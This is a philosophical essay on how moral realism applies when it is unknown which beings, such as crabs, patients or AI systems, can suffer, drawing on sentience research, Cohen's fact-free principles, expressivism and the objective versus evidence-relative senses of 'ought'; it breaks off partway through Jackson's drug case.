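# Moral realism and uncertainty about which beings can suffer

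## Moral realism, sentience and the problem of acting in ignorance

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone believes or wants. A realist might say, for example, that causing suffering without good reason is wrong. Applying that claim requires some knowledge of which beings can suffer, and nobody yet knows whether a great many beings can, including most invertebrates, some people with severe brain injuries, and perhaps some machines. How people should act on a moral truth when they lack the facts it depends on is a question partly for ethics and partly for the philosophy of mind.

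A cook killing a crab has to choose a method without knowing what the crab will feel, if anything. The easiest is to drop it into boiling water. The cook could also chill it first, which stops it moving, or use double spiking, which means driving a spike through each of its two main nerve centres in quick succession. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) thought double spiking reasonable on the evidence they had. They recommended a ban on boiling crabs alive wherever a more humane method is available, unless the crabs are first effectively stunned with electricity. They had no confidence that chilling makes a crab unconscious, because it may only stop the crab from moving. They were also unsure about stunning. When researchers stunned crayfish and then dropped them into boiling water, the animals' nerves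 responded much less than those of unstunned crayfish, but they still responded. Nobody knows what the seizure caused by stunning feels like, or whether it feels like anything.

Whether it is wrong to boil a crab alive seems to depend on whether crabs feel pain, which nobody has established. If they do, boiling one alive seems plainly wrong when the cook could kill it with a spike first. If they feel nothing, the method makes no difference to the crab, and the cook may as well use whichever is easiest.

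The law does not resolve the cook's uncertainty, because ministers can decide what a cook may legally do with a crab but not whether the crab feels it. English rules on killing animals forbid causing "any avoidable pain, distress or suffering", as quoted in a trade body's notice, SAGB's *crustacean welfare statement* (2026). A rule like that forbids boiling crabs only if crabs can be in pain. In December 2025 the government published a strategy for England promising guidance that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill them. The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms* reported this as a coming ban. The following July, UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) described a letter urging the new Welsh government to say the same as the strategy.

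### Realism and its rivals

Moral anti-realism, the denial of moral realism, takes several forms. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but never do, much like claims about witches. Expressivists think that calling it wrong to boil an animal alive expresses an attitude against doing so and does not describe anything. Constructivists think that moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on some standpoint, such as what people would agree to under fair conditions. Realists are divided between naturalists, who think moral facts are natural facts, and non-naturalists, who think they are a further kind of fact.

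If moral realism is true, the wrongness of needless suffering does not depend on anyone's opinion. Whether a crab suffers when boiled does not depend on opinion either, so the cook could do something wrong that no one ever discovers. Anti-realists face the problem too, since an expressivist who hates cruelty will also want to know whether boiling a crab is cruel. But some constructivists can avoid it in a way that realists cannot, by asking what rule people ignorant of the facts would agree to and treating the answer as all the moral truth there is on the matter. A realist who thinks the truth may be beyond our knowledge has to explain how it bears on someone who cannot know it.

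In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 professional philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. About a thousand answered a more detailed question, on which 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. The figures are six years old, and the number of philosophers who hold a metaethical view is weak evidence of whether it is true. But they do show that realism is a common view among philosophers, so a large part of the profession faces the cook's version of the problem.

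### Consciousness, sentience and moral status

The word "suffer" combines several ideas. A being has phenomenal consciousness, or consciousness for short, if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be in one of its states, such as tasting vinegar. A bottle presumably has no experiences. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Philosophers call the good or bad character of a state its valence, and some think a state can have valence without being conscious.

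In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers points out that some writers use "sentience" for consciousness in general, some for the capacity for pleasure and suffering, and some for mere responsiveness to the senses. Birch and colleagues define it as the capacity to have feelings, including warmth and hunger, though in practice they concentrate on the unpleasant ones.

A moral patient, or a being with moral status, is one whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A cup has no moral status, so someone who smashes one may wrong its owner but not the cup. Sentientism is the view that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. The "if" implies that a crab's pain matters morally, supposing it feels any, and the "only if" implies that a cook cannot wrong a crab that isn't sentient.

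Chalmers, who traces this view to Bentham and Singer, readily accepts that a being matters morally if it can feel pleasure or pain. But he thinks a conscious being that felt neither would still matter, so he finds the claim that only sentient beings matter close to obviously false. He therefore agrees with sentientists about a crab that suffers, but disagrees with them about what the cook may do if the crab turns out to be conscious without any good or bad feelings.

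### Why the facts are hard to get

Crabs have nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damaging heat, acid or injury. This is only weak evidence that crabs feel pain, because a nervous system can detect damage without feeling anything. Birch and colleagues give the example of a hand on a hot stove, which begins to pull back before the pain arrives. The pain therefore cannot have started the movement, and an animal that jerks away from heat may have the reflex without the pain.

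The best evidence that another person is in pain is that the person can say so. Other mammals cannot, so scientists rely on their similarity to humans. Mammals share with humans a neocortex, the layered outer tissue of the brain that has the closest known link to human experience, and nearly all scientists accept that mammals feel. Birds have a structure that looks different but has similar connections, and most scientists think that birds feel too. Fish have nothing that closely resembles a neocortex, and some scientists doubt that they feel. Similarity gives little support for feeling in crabs, whose lineage separated from the human one over 500 million years ago and whose brains lack even the basic vertebrate plan. But the lack of human-like parts does not prove that an animal cannot feel, because different structures can serve the same function. Octopuses, for example, can see with eyes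 that are organised quite differently from those of mammals.

What remains is mostly behaviour. Birch and colleagues drew up eight criteria, some neural and some behavioural, with the aim of getting past reflexes. For true crabs they had high or very high confidence in five:

- nociceptors;
- brain regions that combine information from several senses;
- responses to harm that change under drugs such as painkillers;
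- flexible protection of an injured part of the body;
- learning to associate or avoid harmful things.

The evidence was thin on the other three: whether the nociceptors connect to those brain regions, whether crabs weigh harm against reward, and whether an injured crab will seek out a painkiller. The authors called the total "strong evidence" of sentience, their grade for meeting at least five of the eight criteria. The grade does not mean that sentience is highly probable. Thin evidence on a criterion does not mean that crabs fail it, because often few people have studied the question. The authors concede that it will always be conceivable for an animal to meet every criterion on such a list and feel nothing.

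More experiments would help up to a point, but the markers of consciousness are themselves hard to check. A psychologist can show people a picture so briefly that they report seeing it on only some trials, then compare their brain activity when they report it with their brain activity when they do not. Any difference is a candidate marker of consciousness. But this method uses people's reports to sort the trials, and crabs give no reports. Using the marker on a crab means assuming that what accompanies consciousness in humans also accompanies it in crabs, which is much of the question being investigated.

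An essay in The Transmitter raises a related objection to public declarations on animal minds. Its author argues that announcing "strong evidence" of consciousness in animals wrongly suggests that scientists can already measure it reliably. That seems right about measurement, but the objection is much weaker against more modest claims, because a person can think consciousness is a realistic possibility without being able to detect it. The New York Declaration of 2024, which biologists and philosophers signed, asserts "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, and the passage that Nautilus quotes names decapods (the group that includes crabs) and insects.

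When the evidence is inconclusive, judgments about which beings are conscious depend heavily on the starting assumption. Scientists have tended to presume that animals lack consciousness until someone shows otherwise. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) observes that some researchers now want to reverse that presumption for animals, and that one could reverse it for all living things. Two people who have read the same studies may disagree about whether crabs are conscious only because they started from different assumptions.

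### Theories that look in different places

With a good theory of consciousness, we would know which markers count, but the many existing theories support different ones. On global workspace theory, roughly, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once, such as memory, speech and planning. A computer program could in principle do the same. On integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical cause-and-effect structure of the system, so a program could copy everything a brain does while the chip running it had almost no consciousness. None of the older philosophical theories behind these scientific ones had a majority in the 2020 survey. Functionalism, which identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, came first with 33%, and dualism, which holds that consciousness is something beyond the physical, had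 22%.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories of consciousness into levels, according to whether they concern behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the workings of a living organism, or the organism's interactions with its surroundings. Their model combines the evidence at each level with a credence, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1, about which level matters. For current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it produced credences in consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this is a test of sensitivity to those assumptions, not an estimate of the true probability. The results depended as much on how they divided credence among the theories as on how they interpreted the evidence. People could therefore agree on every observation of a system and still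 disagree widely about whether it is conscious.

The same disagreement extends beyond crabs and chatbots, though each case lacks a different piece of evidence. An unresponsive patient has a human brain, but injury has taken away the speech and movement that would normally show what is going on in it. A fetus's brain is still forming, so the dispute is largely about when experience begins. A neural organoid, a small cluster of brain tissue grown from stem cells, has living human neurons but no body, and so no behavior to observe. AI systems, by contrast, have no neurons but will discuss their feelings at any length. They learned to do so from human writing, which makes their reports much weaker evidence than a person's.

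According to UC Riverside's *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness almost certainly does not depend on flesh and blood. If he is right, machines can't be ruled out just because they lack flesh and blood, but this would not settle whether any particular machine is conscious. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, finds flat denials of AI consciousness as dubious as confident claims of it, and suspects that both are shorthand for moral stances.

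### How the experts divide

In the 2020 survey about 1,100 philosophers also said which groups they thought had at least some conscious members.

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject or lean against |
|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% |
| Newborn babies | 84% | 5% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% |
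| AI systems of 2020 | 3% | 82% |

The survey did not ask about crabs. Most respondents attributed consciousness to fish, but they split almost evenly on flies, with over a quarter taking neither side. Because the survey asked about consciousness and not sentience, even a clear majority would not quite settle how a sentientist should act. People who study animals seem readier to attribute consciousness to them. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 animal behaviour researchers, who ascribed emotions and consciousness to a broad range of species. The sample is small, and perhaps sympathetic to animals.

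The row on the AI systems of 2020 is out of date, since those philosophers answered before the current chatbots existed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a later survey in which AI researchers gave a median credence of 1% that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25% that it would exist by 2034 and 70% that it would by 2100. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Caviola and Saad, in which 67 specialists gave a median of 20% for conscious digital systems by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The samples differ, and people who work on digital minds may be inclined to expect them, but neither group treated the question as settled.

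Agreeing on which beings have minds would not make people agree on how to treat them either. In the 2020 survey, 48% of philosophers thought it permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. So many accepted that cats are conscious that plenty of that 48% must also believe some animals have experiences.

The cook has to do something with the crab before anyone knows whether it can suffer. Does the truth that needless suffering is wrong already bind the cook, or only once somebody shows that crabs suffer? The answer may depend on whether "ought" refers to all the facts or only to the evidence the cook has. Does anyone have to settle the metaphysics of consciousness before the cook can act well? If a mere chance that the crab can feel is reason enough to use the spike, what justifies that precaution, and what keeps the same reasoning from extending to flies, worms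 and software, however great the burden?

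## How a moral truth applies to a being whose sentience is unknown

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls a claim about reasons pure if it doesn't depend on any non-moral claim, and mixed if a pure claim and some non-moral facts jointly make it true. Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, illustrate the difference with a simple utilitarianism, on which people ought always to do whatever produces the most pleasure on balance. If that is the basic truth about what people ought to do, it is a pure truth. Now suppose that tasteless jokes would spoil a certain party. It is then a mixed truth that nobody ought to tell them there, because it would be false if the guests loved such jokes.

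"If a being can suffer, its suffering counts" is a candidate for a pure moral truth. It doesn't imply that crabs can suffer, or that anything can. "It is wrong to boil this crab alive" would be a mixed truth, because it also depends on several facts: that the crab can suffer, that boiling would make it suffer more than killing it with a spike would, and that the cook has a spike and no good reason to boil the crab instead. The cook can easily check for a spike, but nobody can yet check whether the crab can suffer.

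For a realist, it is already true or false that boiling crabs alive for no good reason is wrong, at least if wrongness depends on all the facts, including those we don't know. If crabs suffer when boiled, cooks who did this a century ago acted wrongly, even if we don't know it yet.

Skarsaune's *How To Be a Moral Platonist* gives one realist account of how a general moral truth applies to a particular case. On this account, goodness and badness belong first to kinds, such as altruism or larceny, and a particular thing is good or bad because it is an instance of a good or bad kind. If suffering is a bad kind of state, then any state of the crab that is an instance of suffering is bad. The cook can therefore be certain that suffering is bad without knowing whether the crab is suffering.

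The conditional "If a being can suffer, its suffering counts" mentions a fact, that a being can suffer. But as the philosopher Thomas Pogge points out, a principle can mention a fact without requiring that fact to hold before the principle applies. The conditional could be true even in a universe that contained only stones.

### Cohen's argument for principles that rest on no facts

The best-known argument that there are such principles comes from the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, in his paper *Facts and Principles* (2003). His target was John Rawls, who thought that even the first principles of justice depend partly on general facts about human life. As Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, reports, Cohen means by a principle a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. By a fact he means any other truth that someone might reasonably think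 supports a principle. The argument has three premises:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more basic principle, which a person could go on accepting after giving up belief in the fact.
3. The series of more basic principles comes to an end.

It follows that anyone who holds a principle because of some fact is also committed to a principle that rests on no fact. Cohen thought the first premise self-evident. He supported the second by challenging his opponents to find a counterexample. He defended the third by saying that people don't have an infinite stock of principles, and that anyone who did wouldn't clearly understand why they held any of them. According to Kofman's *How Insensitive* (2012), Cohen expected the series of principles to end within about five steps.

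Cohen's own example is keeping promises. Suppose people should keep promises because this lets others pursue their projects. That is a reason only if people should help others pursue their projects. Someone might accept that principle because helping people with their projects shows respect for rational beings, which is a reason only if people should respect rational beings. This last principle doesn't depend on whether there are any rational beings.

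The same questions can be asked about the crab. Suppose the cook thinks that nobody should boil crabs alive because boiling hurts them. Their pain supports this rule only if people shouldn't hurt animals without good reason. If asked why people shouldn't, the cook might answer that animals can suffer, which is relevant only if suffering matters in any being that suffers. A cook who came to believe that crabs feel nothing would drop the rule about crabs but could keep the principle about suffering.

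The series might instead have ended with a more basic principle about wants, if the cook thought that suffering counts because the sufferer wants it to stop. Cohen's argument, if it works, shows that the rule about crabs rests on *some* fact-free principle, but not that this principle is about suffering.

Cohen's second premise looks weak if its only support is a challenge to opponents. Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, borrows a better defence from David Miller. "Boiling hurts crabs" doesn't entail "nobody should boil crabs" without another premise, and that premise must be a principle because it has to explain why the hurt matters. Johannsen uses this to answer Lea Ypi's objection that if every reason needs explaining, the last principle does too, and so on forever. The added principle makes the argument valid, and a valid argument needs no more premises. Cohen denied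 making the mistake of Lewis Carroll's tortoise, who keeps demanding another premise for an argument that is already valid, and Johannsen's reading supports that denial.

But a valid argument can have terrible premises. Robert Jubb's example, which Johannsen discusses, is someone who believes that everyone under six feet tall is evil and that everyone evil should be killed. The second belief is a principle that connects the supposed fact about short people to the conclusion that they should be killed, exactly as Cohen requires. So Cohen's argument shows that people who object to boiling crabs because it hurts the crabs are committed to some principle that suffering counts, but it can't show that suffering does count. They have to defend that principle in some other way.

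They may well defend it by starting from cases. In a comment on Mandle's post, the philosopher Thomas Hurka distinguished what explains a truth from how people discover it. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but people learned about gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, someone could come to believe that suffering counts by thinking about burnt hands and beaten dogs, even if those cases aren't what makes the principle true.

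### Whether the conditional is trivial

Kofman objects that fact-free principles are too easy to produce. Anyone who thinks that a fact F supports a principle P is committed to "if F, then P". This conditional still holds if F turns out to be false, so it qualifies as fact-free, but it explains nothing. Suppose George ought to visit his mother in hospital. It doesn't help to add that anyone identical to George, in the same situation, should visit their mother. Kofman thinks Cohen's supposedly ultimate principle must either repeat the original facts with an "if" in front or become so general that it leaves out whatever was morally important about them.

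Unlike "If boiling hurts crabs, nobody should boil crabs", the principle "If a being can suffer, its suffering counts" isn't trivial in this way by Kofman's own standard, since he accepts that a principle can explain a narrower one by being more general. It covers lobsters and unresponsive patients as well as crabs, and it implies that having a shell is no reason in itself to ignore an animal's pain. People can also reject it without getting any facts wrong. For example, someone who thinks that only rational beings matter for their own sake can know that dogs feel pain. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, makes a similar point against the charge of triviality, saying that the most basic principles are likely to be substantive, such as the principle that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern.

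Kofman also objects that any plausible principle needs a great many exceptions. A promise may not bind if it was made under duress or if keeping it would cause serious harm, and listing every exception would make "keep your promises" very long. "Never cause suffering" would have the same problem, since it would need an exception for dentists, among others. "Its suffering counts" is a much weaker claim, so it avoids most of the exceptions. But it leaves open how much a crab's suffering counts against the burden of preventing it, which is most of what a cook or a legislator would want to know.

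Fact-free principles are also vulnerable to counterexamples that may never occur. Johannsen shows this in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* with the old objection that utilitarianism could justify slavery. Someone who proposes utilitarianism only as a policy for society can reply that slavery will never in fact maximise happiness. That reply doesn't rescue it as a fundamental principle, because it would still imply that slavery would be right if it did maximise happiness. Likewise, a conscious being with no good or bad feelings, like the one Chalmers imagines, is a fair test of sentientism's claim that *only* sentient beings matter, even if no such being ever exists. The claim that suffering counts faces fewer such cases. Perhaps the most awkward is the murderer whose suffering some people think is deserved, but this case has little bearing on crabs,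 since hardly anyone thinks they deserve to be boiled.

Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that the truth of a moral principle is not part of what makes a given act wrong. On that view, the crab's pain, if there is any, could make boiling it wrong without the principle "if crabs feel pain, boiling them is wrong" being part of the explanation. But the principle could still be true, and the cook could still reason with it. It also doesn't have to be true in every possible world. Rosen (2017), in *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, argues that Scanlon, given his other views, should accept that some pure principles are contingent. The cook only needs a principle whose truth doesn't depend on what crabs feel.

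Realists still have to explain how moral properties are tied to non-moral ones. Enoch and McPherson point out that a pure moral truth such as utilitarianism ties a moral property to a non-moral one in every possible case. Anyone puzzled that moral facts never vary independently of other facts will find this tie just as puzzling, and the same goes for the tie between suffering and mattering morally. But this is a problem for realism itself, and it arises as much for human suffering as for a crab's.

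### A moral truth about risk

The principle about suffering gives the cook a reason to act only if the crab can suffer. The premises "if the crab suffers, its suffering counts" and "the crab may suffer" imply only that there may be suffering that counts.

But there could also be a pure truth about risk, that if a person's evidence leaves a realistic chance that an act will cause suffering, that chance is a reason against the act. Like the principle about suffering, this one doesn't imply that there are any crabs, or any evidence about them. But its condition is about evidence, and we know fairly well what the evidence about crabs is, even though we don't know whether they can suffer. If the evidence that Birch and colleagues reviewed establishes a realistic chance, the condition is already met, and it follows as a mixed truth that a cook who knows of this evidence has a reason to use the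 spike. The cook would have had that reason even if crabs later turned out to feel nothing.

We already accept something like this for beings whose capacity for consciousness isn't in dispute. A surgeon who isn't sure that the anaesthetic has worked has a reason not to cut yet, even if the patient wouldn't in fact feel the knife. The surgeon's doubt is easier to remove than the cook's, since the surgeon can wait and test again. But it is hard to see why the cook should have less reason to take care because nobody can remove the doubt.

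Cohen's questions also apply to the cook. Why does the fact that crabs might suffer support using the spike? The answer has to be a principle about the risk of suffering, which the principle that suffering counts doesn't cover. The cook could try to derive the principle about risk from the one about suffering and a general theory of how to choose under uncertainty, or could treat it as basic. Either way, it is an additional commitment that someone could reject. A person who accepts only that suffering counts can boil the crab and consistently say that nobody has shown that it suffers, but someone who also accepts the principle about risk has to admit a reason against boiling it, though perhaps a weak one. The two could agree on every known fact about crabs, because their disagreement is about morality.

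The principle about risk concerns what a cook has reason to do when a crab might suffer. It is consistent with the fact that a mere chance of suffering isn't bad for anyone. If crabs feel nothing, the cook who boils one hasn't harmed it. Whether a cook who ignores the risk acts wrongly, or only unreasonably, depends on what "ought" means.

Which beings the principle covers also depends on the word "realistic". Without it, even the tiniest chance of suffering would give us a reason to spare bean sprouts. If we require a high enough chance, the principle excludes crabs as well as sprouts. Someone who accepts the principle therefore still has to decide how likely suffering must be, and how much burden a given chance can justify.

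### What realism adds

People who aren't moral realists can accept most of this. Cohen said that his argument was neutral between realism and its rivals, and Bertram agrees that it poses no threat to someone who thinks principles only express attitudes. An expressivist's most basic attitude might well be opposition to suffering wherever it occurs, and they can hold that attitude without knowing whether crabs suffer. The argument must be combined with a commitment to moral objectivity to yield objective moral truths that are logically independent of what the world happens to be like.

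Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, argue that Cohen's neutrality keeps his argument from refuting constructivism. His thesis concerns the logical structure of principles, whereas constructivists ask how to justify principles, and they appeal to facts because they are agnostic about whether there are objective moral facts. To refute them, Cohen would have to take a position on whether such facts exist, which he wanted to avoid.

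That seems right about the three premises taken alone. But Bertram reports that Cohen also had a more specific complaint. Rawls's procedure for choosing principles treats people as free and equal, and the claim that they deserve this treatment rests either on no fact or on a further principle that rests on no fact. Mandle (2003), in *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism*, replies that Rawls never held the view Cohen attacks, since not everything in Rawls's constructivism is constructed.

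Suppose a constructivist asks what rules people would agree to if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. If they might turn out to be crabs, they would probably want a rule against boiling crabs alive, in case crabs can feel it. Otherwise, crabs get only as much protection as the humans choose to give them. No fact about crabs determines who is included in the procedure. A constructivist who includes every being that can suffer has already assumed that suffering counts, and so can't claim to have constructed that principle.

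Realism and its rivals differ most over what a person can mean by saying "I may be wrong about whether crabs matter". A realist can mean that they may be wrong about what crabs feel, or about whether what crabs feel matters morally. According to realism, everyone alive could be mistaken about either.

Constructivists understand the first kind of mistake in the same way, but not the second. They hold that moral correctness depends on what we believe, desire or choose (*Constructivism in Metaethics*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this view, someone who is wrong about whether crabs matter is wrong about what their own commitments imply, or about what some idealised procedure would produce. People can still easily make such mistakes. For example, a cook who hates cruelty but has never thought about crabs may well be inconsistent.

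Some constructivists accept that a person whose values are perfectly coherent cannot be mistaken about what to value. Sharon Street grants that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued torture for its own sake would have reason to torture people. By the same reasoning, a perfectly coherent cook who cared nothing for crustaceans would not be making a mistake. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks no such cook could exist. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018) she argues that valuing our own good commits us to valuing the good of other animals. If her argument works, it gives constructivists a reason to protect any animal that can suffer, however fond of animals anyone is. That reason depends on her argument, whereas a realist can hold that the suffering would count even if every such argument failed.

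### Moral doubt for expressivists and error theorists

Expressivists can easily call moral claims true. On the minimalist account of truth in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), calling a claim true only asserts it again, so an expressivist who opposes cruelty can say it is true that cruelty is wrong. Doubt is harder for expressivists to explain, because an attitude isn't a description that might fail to match the world.

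Simon Blackburn suggests that when I say I may be wrong, I am allowing that I might change my mind if I were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. Andy Egan argues that, on this account, if my indifference to crabs would survive every change I would count as an improvement, I can't coherently think it mistaken, though I can still think other people's equally stable attitudes are mistaken. Realists don't have to accept this rather smug position.

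Michael Smith raised a different objection in 2002. A moral judgment involves both a degree of certainty and a degree of importance. The cook might be nearly certain that boiling a crab is a minor wrong, or very unsure whether it is a grave one. If these judgments are beliefs, there is a place for each quantity: the certainty is how strongly the cook believes something, and the importance is part of *what* the cook believes. But if they are desires or similar attitudes, Smith argued, they have only one strength. If that strength represents importance, nothing is left to represent certainty. (Smith also discussed how well a judgment holds up against new information, but he thought that the stability of a desire could represent that.)

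The objection applies to doubt about whether a crab's suffering counts, or how much, but not to the cook's doubt about what crabs feel, which is an ordinary belief on anyone's view. The first doubt still matters for precaution, because a small chance that something is gravely wrong may call for more care than near certainty that it is slightly wrong.

James Lenman and Michael Ridge replied by adding a belief to the attitude. On their view, the cook's certainty is roughly confidence about what an idealised judge would approve of. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson objected that someone could be sure what the ideal judge would approve of and still wonder whether it was right. Andrew Sepielli (2012) took a different approach, which I think is more promising for crabs.

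On his account, an attitude varies in strength, and what it is directed at also comes in degrees. The cook might weakly favour blaming people heavily for boiling crabs, where the weak favour represents low certainty and the heavy blame represents great importance. This gives expressivists the two quantities they need, but it is less clear why strengths of favour should obey the rules of probability, as degrees of belief are supposed to.

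Error theorists think that "crabs matter" and "humans matter" are both false if they are moral claims. So someone certain of error theory can't be unsure whether crabs matter morally, but can still wonder whether crabs suffer and want to spare them if they do. Few people are entitled to that certainty, though, and anyone less certain has a further argument to consider.

### The wager

Jacob Ross gave the argument in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). Suppose the cook has a credence of 0.9 that nothing matters and 0.1 that suffering counts. If nothing matters, we can assign every option a value of zero. If suffering counts, the spike is better than the pot by some amount *d*, because crabs may suffer. The expected advantage of the spike is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × *d*, and it stays positive for any credence above zero that suffering counts. Ross concludes that we should be guided by theories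 on which our choices make a difference, even if we think them unlikely. He doesn't conclude that those theories are true, and the cook can act on one without believing it.

In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), William MacAskill pointed out that someone who thinks nothing has value doesn't think that everything has a value of zero. Nihilism therefore can't enter the sum as zero or any other number, so the expected value of the spike is undefined, and any credence at all in nihilism would make every such calculation undefined. It seems sensible to ignore the possibilities in which the options have no value to compare, but this requires an extra rule of choice that the ordinary theory of expected value doesn't supply.

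Even with that rule, the wager only supports acting as though *something* matters, and a theory on which only the diners' pleasure matters would satisfy it just as well. To conclude that the spike is the better choice, the cook also needs some reason to give more weight to the theory on which suffering counts than to the diners' theory.

The wager also doesn't favour realism over all its rivals. Constructivists and expressivists think that some things matter, so a cook who is torn between realism and constructivism has something at stake whichever is true. A constructivist has no obvious reason to accept that mattering in the realist's sense is more important than mattering in the constructivist's.

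### Whether calling a state suffering is itself a moral judgment

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, rejects the assumption made so far that what a crab feels is a plain matter of fact. A crab's nervous system detects damage, combines information, learns and controls movement. In his view, consciousness is not a further hidden property that these processes either produce or fail to produce. Someone who knew everything about how the crab worked would still have to decide whether to call any of it suffering, and Tomasik thinks this is partly a decision about what to care about. He is willing to care at least a little about very simple systems, including some computer programs that learn from rewards.

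Luke Muehlhauser took a related but more cautious view in a 2017 report on consciousness and moral patienthood for the funder Open Philanthropy. He doesn't assume moral realism, and he expects our concept of consciousness to change as the science improves. So he asked which animals are conscious in a way that he would care about if he could learn and reflect far more than he has. He gave probabilities for several species, including a crab. Each probability combines a guess about the animal with a guess about what he would value on reflection. Two people could therefore agree about what goes on inside a crab and still give different probabilities.

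If Tomasik is right, the claim "if a being can suffer, its suffering counts" is nearly trivial, because when we call a state suffering we have already partly decided that it counts. The hard moral question is then whether to call the crab's states suffering, and neuroscientists can't answer that. Their experiments would still be relevant, because someone who cares about animals that guard their wounds will want to know whether crabs do.

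One reply to Tomasik is that a toothache hurts whether or not anyone decides to care about it, so if the crab's state is like a toothache, it hurts too. Tomasik can answer that a toothache is a clear case, and that being sure of it doesn't tell us how much like a toothache a crab's state has to be to count as pain. This answer has some force, since nobody has a settled account of which similarities matter. But not knowing this doesn't mean there is no fact about it, so a realist about consciousness can accept that we don't know and still think that the crab either feels something or doesn't.

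### Realism that starts from feelings

Some moral realists find value in experience itself. In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we get our idea of badness from states such as pain. Pain feels like something that ought not to be happening, and Rawlette holds that badness consists in that felt quality.

Neil Sinhababu reaches a similar view by elimination. He argues that people disagree so widely about morality that most of our ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. He thinks looking inward at our own experience is more reliable, and that it shows us pleasure is good as directly as it shows us lemon yellow is bright. Setting aside the unreliable methods leaves him with hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself.

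On these views, finding that the crab is in pain is finding that something bad is happening. That would answer Enoch and McPherson's puzzle about why suffering and badness always go together, since the badness would be part of what the suffering is. But it also makes moral truth depend on the nature of consciousness. Illusionists about consciousness think that experiences don't really have the felt qualities they seem to have. Many moral realists could accept this and look for another account of why pain matters. Rawlette couldn't easily do so, because she thinks badness is itself a felt quality.

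Looking inward also probably doesn't tell us as much as Sinhababu needs. We learn that pain is unpleasant and that we want it to stop, but it seems to be a further claim that pain is bad in a sense that gives *other* people a reason to stop it. G. E. Moore's question also applies here, since someone can admit that a torturer enjoys his work and still ask whether there is anything good about the enjoyment. Hedonists reply that the pleasure is good in itself and that the victim's pain vastly outweighs it. This answer is consistent, but people don't find it just by attending to their own pleasures.

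The principle about risk is even harder to find by attending to what pain is like, because a chance of pain doesn't feel like anything. Even if all value lies in feelings, the cook needs a further principle to get from "this crab may be in pain" to a reason for using the spike, and such attention can't supply it.

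## What a person ought to do when the deciding fact is unknown

Philosophers distinguish several senses of "ought". What a person ought to do in the objective sense depends on all the facts, known or not. In the evidence-relative sense it depends on the evidence available to that person, and in the belief-relative sense on what the person actually believes. Suppose that crabs in fact feel nothing, but a cook who has read the evidence that Birch and colleagues collected thinks there is a realistic chance that they do feel, and uses the spike. The spike wasted a little time given all the facts, but it was the sensible choice given the cook's evidence. A second cook has read the same review but is sure, for no good reason, that shellfish are too simple to feel anything. This cook ought to use the spike in the evidence-relative sense, but has no reason to use it in the belief-relative sense.

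In *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit describes an agent who has every reason to believe that an act will save someone's life, but the act kills that person. He calls such an act objectively wrong but subjectively right. By "subjectively" he means relative to what the agent has reason to believe, though other writers use the word only to mean relative to what the agent actually believes.

The belief-relative sense of "ought" is a poor candidate for what people really ought to do. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, objects that it would let people escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth for which they have overwhelming evidence. The result is worse if it also covers moral beliefs, because people with horrendous moral views would then act rightly as long as they followed them, as Mason (2017) explains in *Do the Right Thing*. A moral realist could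 still hold that people ought to do what they believe best, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks, but then people could be wrong about very little of what they ought to do.

The serious dispute is between objectivists, who hold that we ought to do whatever is in fact best, and perspectivists, who hold that what we ought to do depends on our evidence.

### Two cases in which the safe choice is never the best one

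The case that has most damaged objectivism comes from a 1991 paper by Frank Jackson. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes it in full. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can choose among three drugs. One is very likely to relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of the others will cure it completely and the third will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

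Jill should obviously give the safe drug, even though she knows that one of the other two is a complete cure. If she ought to do what is in fact best, she ought to give the cure and not the safe drug. But she doesn't know which drug is the cure, so trying to give it would mean taking an even chance of killing someone to clear up their skin.

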